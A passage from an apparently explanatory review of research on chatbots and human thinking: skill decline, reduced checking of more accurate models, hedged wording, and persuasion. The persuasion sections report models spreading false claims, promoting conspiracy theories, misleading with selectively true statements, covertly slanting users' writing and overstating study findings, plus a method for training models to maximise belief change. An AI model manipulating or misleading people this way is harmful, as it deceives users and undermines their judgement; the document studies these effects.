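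These trials differ in several ways, including the students' age, the subject, the model and the test, so nobody can yet say how much each difference affects the results. Final grades also measure unaided skill less directly than a supervised exam does, because they can reflect missed coursework.

Few of the studies measure how long an effect lasts. Corbett and Tangen did so in an experiment, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed, on whether a chatbot could correct people's mistaken beliefs about psychology. Right after the conversation, participants held the mistaken belief 37 points less strongly, on a 100-point scale, than people who had discussed something neutral. Two months later the difference was 21 points, but more than half of the narrowing occurred because the comparison group's belief had weakened without any correction. A chatbot's effect on what people know can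 therefore last for months, and a shrinking gap does not always mean that people are losing what they learned.

### Do existing abilities decline?

Much of the public alarm about lost abilities comes from weaker evidence, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews. In the best-known study, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or without help. The more help people had, the weaker the connections between brain regions in the recordings. In the first session, 83% of those who used a language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

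The study was small, and a published comment by Kohrs and colleagues documents problems in its analysis and reporting. Even if the recordings are sound, they show only that people put in less effort while offloading some of the writing to a model, not that their brains worked less well afterwards. The failure to quote is also to be expected from people who had not composed the sentences themselves.

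Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. The workers also said their effort had shifted from producing information to checking and combining it. Because the survey relied on self-reports collected at one point in time, it cannot show that AI made anyone think less. The link between confidence and less critical thinking could also arise because people trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought.

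The most direct evidence that professionals lose a skill after relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, though the AI was software that spots growths in images, not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the fall reflects the doctors' skill, they got worse at something they could already do, with serious consequences for patients. But only 19 doctors took part, and critics point out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

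To test for a similar decline with language models, researchers would have to measure experienced writers or programmers before they start using a model, follow them for months or years, and compare them with colleagues who do not use one. The experiments on fractions, puzzles and schoolwork were not designed to do this.

### How far the calculator comparison carries

Calculators once prompted similar fears. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. This is good evidence against the general claim that handing over part of a task must weaken the mind. The finding is also consistent with the results of the newer trials in which teachers decided how students would use a language model.

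The comparison with calculators is limited because a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a language model can read the question, choose the method and write out the argument. The calculator studies also took place in classrooms where a teacher chose the exercises, whereas someone with a chatbot at home can hand over a whole assignment. Margondai and colleagues see this as a reason why language models might not follow the pattern seen with calculators, but regard it as a hypothesis that still lacks strong support.

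Some losses of skill would be acceptable, since few adults need to do long division by hand. On Hila's view, it would matter more if an accountant could no longer spot an implausible total, since that is the accountant's own field. A child who never learns fractions has a different problem, because algebra depends on fractions.

### Designs that keep people thinking

If the harm comes from handing over the thinking, software could require people to do some of it themselves. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs with an AI model. For the first brief, about half of them had to use a planning panel before they could get a draft from the model. The panel asked them to specify their goals and break the task into steps, and it offered options suited to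 the assignment. Nobody had the panel for the second brief.

The panel improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations and the second, written without it, by 0.21. Another language model scored the briefs, but human raters who read 107 of them saw a larger advantage. On the second brief, people who had used the panel also gave the model clearer and better organised instructions, which scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the others. Three days later, 65% of those who had used the panel could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

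Both groups used AI throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether planning makes up for what people lose by not writing the brief themselves. It shows that people can become better at directing a model. Remembering the topic of a brief is also a very weak test of whether someone has thought about it.

Making people work alone before they use a model is a popular idea with mixed results. Kewenig and colleagues describe a study in which students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a model did best on a later task without it. But Fischer and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did significantly better than those who had to read on their own for the first 10 of 25 minutes. The timing may matter less when students use AI to understand a text than when they use it to generate ideas. Less effort also does not always mean less learning. In another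 study that Kewenig and colleagues cite, people who practised with AI-written examples of cover letters put in less effort but later wrote better letters unaided.

Practice can also require students to act on their mistakes. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a rule that students must answer three mathematics questions correctly in a row. The rule alone did not improve results on a delayed test. Adding an AI tutor produced gains of borderline statistical significance, mostly on material the students had practised.

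Feedback on a model's mistakes might help people avoid learning them. In an experiment with 86 medical students, some trained with a simulated AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of case. When these students later worked alone, they got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had trained without AI. In a related study, some students learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. They later did better than other AI users on cases that depended on a hidden rule (56% correct, compared with 46 to 48%), but worse on cases with familiar rules, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the correct answer to every hidden-rule case was "positive", so these students may simply have become more likely to give that answer.

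Designs like these also depend on users accepting the extra effort. The planning panel raised the average time for the first brief from 16 to 28 minutes. People who used it produced better work, but they found the task more demanding and rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. Preference training rewards quick impressions like these, so by that standard the panel would have looked like a mistake. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in large parts of the assignment's own wording as their instructions to the model, despite a bonus for good work.

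## Do people check answers less as models become more accurate?

As chatbots make fewer mistakes, people who check their answers find fewer, and may stop checking. The mistakes that remain could then do more damage than before, because fewer would be caught before people act on them. Li and colleagues describe this as part of an "accuracy paradox", arguing that greater accuracy can increase blind trust and lead to weaker checks on a model's answers. There is some evidence that people are less vigilant when they believe a tool is good. But most people probably check so little in everyday use already that checking even less wouldn't cancel the benefit of fewer errors.

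### The arithmetic of unchecked errors

Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its users check 95% of the answers and notice every error in the ones they check. Undetected errors then make up 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of all answers. Now suppose a better model gets only 1% of its answers wrong, but its users check only 20% of them. Undetected errors rise to 1% × 80%, or 0.8%, of all answers, even though the model makes a tenth as many errors.

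If users instead checked only half of the old model's answers, they missed errors in 5% of all answers. With the new model, that figure is at most 1%, even if users check nothing, because only 1% of its answers contain errors. In this example, the figure can rise only if users caught more than 90% of the old model's errors.

Total harm could still rise if the remaining errors are more harmful. If users who checked half of the answers stop checking altogether with the more accurate model, the share of answers that are wrong and go uncaught falls from 5% to 1%, so each remaining error would have to do more than five times as much harm on average. That is possible if people trust a better model with more important questions. They may also ask it many more questions, which would increase the number of errors they accept even if the rate fell.

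If errors were harder to spot, the figure would rise toward 1% but could not exceed it. Rarity alone can make errors harder to spot. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of their targets when targets were rare. In one of the studies, they missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the images. If checking a chatbot's answers is at all similar, few people would catch 90% of errors in the first place.

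### How much checking is worth the time?

Some reduction in checking is sensible. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long people should check a model's drafts to minimize the total time they spend, including time spent dealing with errors they miss. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to clean up if missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)).

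The best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error and about four minutes if 2% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A more accurate model therefore saves checking time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that get through until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. After that, further improvements do reduce them.

In this model, well-informed people check less as the language model improves, which cancels the improvement but never makes the result worse. The result gets worse only if people overestimate the language model's accuracy. Someone who thinks that 1% of drafts contain an error, when 10% do, will check for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error. The paradox therefore occurs only if people's trust grows faster than the language model's accuracy.

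People could easily check answers less as models become more accurate, because rare errors are hard to count. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.85% of a model's drafts contain an error, a user would have to check about 352 of them carefully and find nothing wrong. Few people do this, so most must rely on a general impression of the model's accuracy.

Lijo tested how over-trust affects AI reviewers that check figures in business briefs. When a reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. This shows that over-trust can lead AI reviewers to miss errors, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

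### Experiments that vary accuracy

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants each. He knew the applicants' ability from test scores. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI system (not a language model), and Dell'Acqua randomly varied its quality and told them how good it was. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each application, more often followed the recommendation automatically, and were less accurate than those with the worse system.

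However, the difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with a system that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. A measure that took recruiters' confidence into account showed a clearer advantage for the less accurate system, though this advantage was only just statistically significant.

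Recruiters with the better system would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so unchecked errors cannot explain why they did so poorly. They must have rejected a correct recommendation in at least a tenth of cases. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in several ways. For example, one was said to have performed "very well" and the other "well", so the accuracy figures may not have caused the change in effort.

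People may respond to accuracy less strongly than the paradox requires. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected more failures than they had seen. The experiment also measured only their willingness to use the tool, not how carefully they would check its work.

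In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, people made better decisions with a more accurate model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people advised by an accurate model scored 0.76, while those advised by a model barely better than guessing scored 0.57. The accurate model alone scored 0.90, so people lost accuracy by overruling it. In another study of lie detection, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), relying on an AI adviser whose accuracy they didn't know could make people less accurate. Those who knew its accuracy avoided the loss by relying on it less.

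People can be badly misled when an AI assistant with a good record suddenly starts giving wrong answers. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers replaced it, without warning, with one that gave wrong answers. Participants mostly accepted these answers, and their accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where they had not watched the relevant part of the video. But the experiment did not include an assistant that had made occasional mistakes earlier, so we can't tell from it how much the good record contributed to participants accepting the wrong answers.

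### How often do people check?

People report checking answers more often than their behaviour suggests. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a search page included an AI summary, participants clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources, and many searches are too trivial to need checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content,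 and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, people opened sources most often with ChatGPT, but only about 12% of the time.

People also question a chatbot's answers within the conversation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The records do not show whether users checked elsewhere. Only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address, while between a fifth and a third appealed to research, experts or some other authority.

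None of these figures measures the share of errors that people catch, but together they suggest that this share is usually far below 90%. If so, greater accuracy should reduce the number of false answers that people accept in everyday use. The paradox is more plausible in work where people now check everything thoroughly, as a careful lawyer does before filing a document in court. Researchers could test the paradox directly by planting errors in the answers of a weaker and a stronger model and following the same users as they moved from one to the other.

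Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people check AI answers less when little is at stake, when they are short of time or when they feel confident in the AI. Some participants chose to check less, but others noticed only afterwards that they had. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". As models become more accurate, people will encounter fewer errors that remind them to check.

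### What an answer's wording says about its reliability

People could check less and still catch most errors if they knew which answers were doubtful. A model's internal probabilities contain some of this information. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports a test of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on multiple-choice questions. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the model had given the correct one a higher probability about 78% of the time.

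Readers normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether the model's confidence is high or low. Mark Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. If a model gives its answers a 60% chance of being right and readers give them 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. In experiments described by UC Irvine (2025), 301 people consistently overestimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

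The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". Participants' confidence moved closer to the model's accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Preference training may discourage such wording, since Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that raters dislike answers that express uncertainty.

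Other trials of hedged wording have had mixed results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. In the paper's own experiment, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word, while a control group saw none of this.

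None of the displays made people more accurate; every group got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. Marking uncertain words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Showing uncertainty for each step reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%, possibly because participants felt the display had done the checking for them. The researchers suggest that accuracy may not have improved because models tend to underestimate their own uncertainty.

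How people interpret a hedge also depends on their language. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese speakers are more likely than English speakers to rely on a hedged answer. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, hedges were only weakly associated with checking. The ratio of replies that checked an answer to replies that accepted it was about 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge.

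### Does fluent text replace judgement?

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that over-trust results from the way chatbots present information. A search engine returns documents for users to compare, whereas a chatbot combines everything into one fluent answer. Users can then feel that they know something without having weighed any evidence, a condition the researchers call "Epistemia". They attribute the danger partly to the chatbot's success, because a convincing answer makes judgement seem optional.

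A fluent sentence is no guarantee that anyone has checked it. But GPT-3.5's probabilities distinguished true continuations from false ones imperfectly, though much better than chance, so the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes them goes too far.

They infer the effect on users from this account of the technology and from known human biases. Steyvers and colleagues found that people treated longer explanations as a sign of accuracy, which supports the inference. The browsing data are harder to interpret. People ended their session on 26% of pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. They may have accepted the summary too readily, or it may have contained what they wanted to know.

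The main reply is that relying on a source without checking it is ordinary and often rational. Few people verify a train timetable, and even Hila accepts some dependence of this kind. In Lijo's model, checking a source that is accurate enough wastes more time than it saves. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study would have made better decisions if they had followed the better system.

This reply works only if people have good reason to think the source is reliable on the question they are asking. A chatbot can be excellent on one topic and poor on another, so a good general record may mislead them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

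Lijo's calculation also assumes that the person deciding how much to check considers all the harm an error could cause. Often much of that harm falls on someone else. Skipping half an hour of checking may make sense for an analyst, even if a wrong figure would harm their client.

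## Can language models shift opinions without saying anything false?

Experiments show that language models can shift opinions, at least for a while, without making a false statement. A model can select the facts that favour one side, suggest the next sentence of someone's essay, or present a cautious finding as a firm one. People who seldom check a chatbot's answers for errors are unlikely to notice what the answers leave out. When models argue openly for a position, however, the most persuasive ones tend to make more false claims, so misleading selection and factual error often occur together.

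### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Averaged across versions of the experiment, agreement rose by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message.

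Information persuaded people more than other kinds of appeal did. A prompt to supply information shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can." Prompts to reframe the issue in moral terms did worse than that simple instruction. Making models larger helped only a little, as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points.

Training for persuasion also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The second model resembles the reward model in preference training, except that it scores belief change instead of approval. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models and made a small one about as persuasive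 as a version of GPT-4o.

Tailoring arguments to personal data, which many people fear will make chatbots persuasive, had little effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one. In the short online debates studied in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 had a clearer advantage over human opponents when it had personal information. Without it, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. That contrast alone does not show that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of personal information directly, with many more people, so their small estimate is more reliable.

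The most persuasive versions were often the least accurate. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same instruction raised the number of checkable claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. At those rates, a typical conversation would contain about 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most eight and two.

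The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up evidence, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no clear link to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Errors look more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. This makes it harder to treat persuasion and factual error as separate harms, because a developer who trains a model to persuade may unintentionally make it less accurate.

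The volume of text chatbots produce also explains much of why they now argue better than people. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chatbots beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to the length and speed of human replies, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

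In a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, an unrestricted chatbot made about 37 checkable claims, or one every 23 seconds. Few people could assess claims at that rate, and the participants mostly didn't. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

Survey participants are paid for their attention, and people may not choose to sit through a language model's arguments otherwise. Party loyalties may also be harder to shift than views on single policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

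### Misleading with accurate claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a model can mislead people without lying. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o, which was permitted to lie, argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, so the truth had no clear advantage.

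In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in favour of conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model's arguments for the theories still raised belief, but by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before.

Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie. A model that argues almost entirely from accurate claims can still mislead people considerably.

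Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A chatbot can mention that a government once ran a secret experiment on its citizens, omit that the experiment has nothing to do with the theory under discussion, and leave the user to connect the two. A few claims were still false, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of true statements. But even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by 5.1 points.

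*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied human and AI persuaders who could lie, some of whom were trying to get people to choose a wrong answer. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading but true statements and no false ones. Still, misleading statements were associated with success in one of the study's analyses, and judges agreed on them less than on any other feature. If developers suppressed only false statements, some persuaders might turn to misleading ones, which are harder to detect.

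Models can also avoid misleading people. Costello and colleagues tested four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Writing help that leans one way

A writing assistant can influence people even when they are not listening to an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call this "latent persuasion" in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. A model that makes some opinions easier to write than others may shift its users' views, even if nobody designed it to.

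*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For the others, GPT-3 suggested how the text might continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour one side. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph supporting the side it favoured. They were also more likely to express that view in a survey afterwards.

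Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in *Science Advances* in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes them. In one experiment, participants wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose assistant suggested text favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so new information cannot explain the whole effect.

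The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks before the other experiment, which covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Telling participants about the bias, whether before or after the experiment, made no difference.

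Warnings seem to work better against open persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that language models may present information selectively, and another that also told people which way the chatbot would try to shift their opinions.

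One possible reason is that people can discount an argument when they know the speaker is arguing for a side, but people using a writing assistant produce the argument themselves. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may infer their opinions from what they have written, or adjust their opinions to match it. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. But warnings can fail in conversations too, as the warnings about sycophantic chatbots did.

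### From one writer to a network

The researchers in these experiments deliberately gave the assistants a strong slant, but ordinary assistants have slants too. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues with thousands of realistic requests for writing help, and found that the models it tested leaned in very similar directions on most issues. A user who switched to another assistant might therefore get much the same slant.

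Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether language models change the opinions expressed in people's posts. They told nine models to improve posts or draft new ones from people's arguments, while preserving the original voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the main test, Google's Gemma 3 made posts less favourable to atheism and more favourable on every other topic, including feminism and abortion. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether the slanted text changes anyone's opinion.

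*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help with writing distorts how readers perceive the writer and the writer's views.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if such edits spread through a social network. Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.4, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. Its first edits raise the average opinion in the posts by 0.04. Each person then forms a new opinion, giving 20% of the weight to their original view and 80% to the edited posts they read. They write new posts based on this opinion, the AI edits those too, and the cycle repeats. The average opinion settles at about 0.51, a rise of 0.11, which is nearly three times the effect of the first edits.

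If λ is the weight people give to their original view and m is the share of a post's opinion that survives editing, the network multiplies the first effect by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). This assumes everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them. The multiplier is larger when people are less stubborn.

The study also included simulations on a real map of who followed whom among about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits based on Gemma's. When the AI edited everything that 60% of users posted about abortion, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial effect. That ratio can be large even when the initial effect is small. The simulated opinions were also invented, and real people hear from friends, newspapers and others whose words no AI has edited. The simulations show how a slight slant could add up, but they are not evidence that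 it has.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

A summary can mislead by dropping the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries replaced a claim about a specific group with one about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

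In one case, a study found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. That may well be true, but the study's conclusion covered only two doses over those 26 weeks and did not mention safety.

The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts for which a summary made a broader claim than the original.

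| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

When models were simply asked for a summary, they narrowed a broader claim in no more than 5% of cases. Asking for accuracy made most models worse and, across the models, roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant can make them think of one. They also suggest that preference training may reward confident, widely applicable answers.

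Human experts did better. For 100 full medical articles, the researchers compared summaries by three models with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The models' odds of including a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' summaries would have. Summaries by press offices or journalists might have been an easier standard for the models to meet, since those writers have more reason to exaggerate.

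The measure is so strict that changing "coffee did not result in more irregular heartbeats" to "does not" counts as overgeneralisation, although few readers would draw a different conclusion from it. The study compared texts and did not test what readers came to believe. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the rates in the table may not apply to current chatbots. Even so, the broadest claims can hide differences between individual patients, much as stereotypes do.

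### Explanations, recommendations and advertisements

Whoever runs a chatbot can influence which facts it selects. The social network X has a feature that uses the chatbot Grok to explain users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements backed the post's position, compared with more than half for posts opposing them.

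The researchers removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn. Only one made a clear difference to the imbalance, which was no longer statistically significant without it. That guideline told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think.) The researchers classified which side each statement supported, not whether it was true, so the statements might all have been accurate.

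Companies could use the same control to sell things. Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to show how preference training can lead a chatbot to recommend products with true but misleading statements. There is also evidence that chatbots can persuade people to give away real money. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence on average, while talking to professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

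In the experiment, a chatbot openly argued for donating a small sum to a charity. A paid recommendation inside an ordinary answer would be different, because the user would have asked for advice and might not know that someone had paid for the recommendation. An answer that accurately praised a sponsor's hotel but left out a better one nearby would contain no false statement.

### Conversations that correct beliefs

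The same abilities can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to theories about events that were still developing.

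The 2026 experiments on promoting and refuting conspiracy theories give further reasons for optimism. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In another of the experiments, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts that supported it, while arguments for it had little effect.

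These results also show that an argument's persuasiveness is not evidence that it is right. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first experiment rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it refuted one. Whether such conversations improve people's beliefs depends mainly on what the developer allows the model to argue.

### When is truthful persuasion manipulative?

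If every sentence is true, something other than falsehood must distinguish manipulation from persuasion. The distinction matters in law as well as ethics, since the European Union bans some manipulative AI systems.

One way to judge whether accurate claims mislead is to check whether the conclusion they support is true. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the argument. By this standard, a chatbot misleads if it uses accurate facts to suggest that the moon landings were fake, but not if it uses them to refute that idea. The standard works well for conspiracy theories, because nearly all of those that participants named were false. It is much less useful for rent caps or the death penalty, where informed people disagree about the right conclusion.

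Persuasion that selects facts is not necessarily manipulative. A barrister presents one side of a case, but the jury knows which side that is and hears from the other side too. A political campaigner mentions only the reasons to vote for a candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the fair comparison for language models is with what people would otherwise have heard.

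A better test is whether the influence would survive if people knew how the model had chosen its words. Disclosure made chatbots less persuasive, which suggests that part of their influence depended on people not knowing their aim. A fact-checking procedure rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims in that experiment as more accurate than not, and in about three quarters of conversations it rated every claim that way. A chatbot that hid its instructions in order to refute a conspiracy theory would also fail this test, although it would leave its users better informed. Some people would accept the concealment for the sake of the result, but it treats users as people to be steered rather than reasoned with.

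Disclosure is not always enough, because people also need to be able to act on what they know. Participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study moved towards the assistant's position even after a warning. A person who receives a claim every 23 seconds may know that the chatbot is arguing for one side and still be unable to work out what it has left out. On this view, a slanted writing assistant is more troubling than a chatbot that openly argues a case, even if the chatbot changes opinions more.

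### How long do the effects last?

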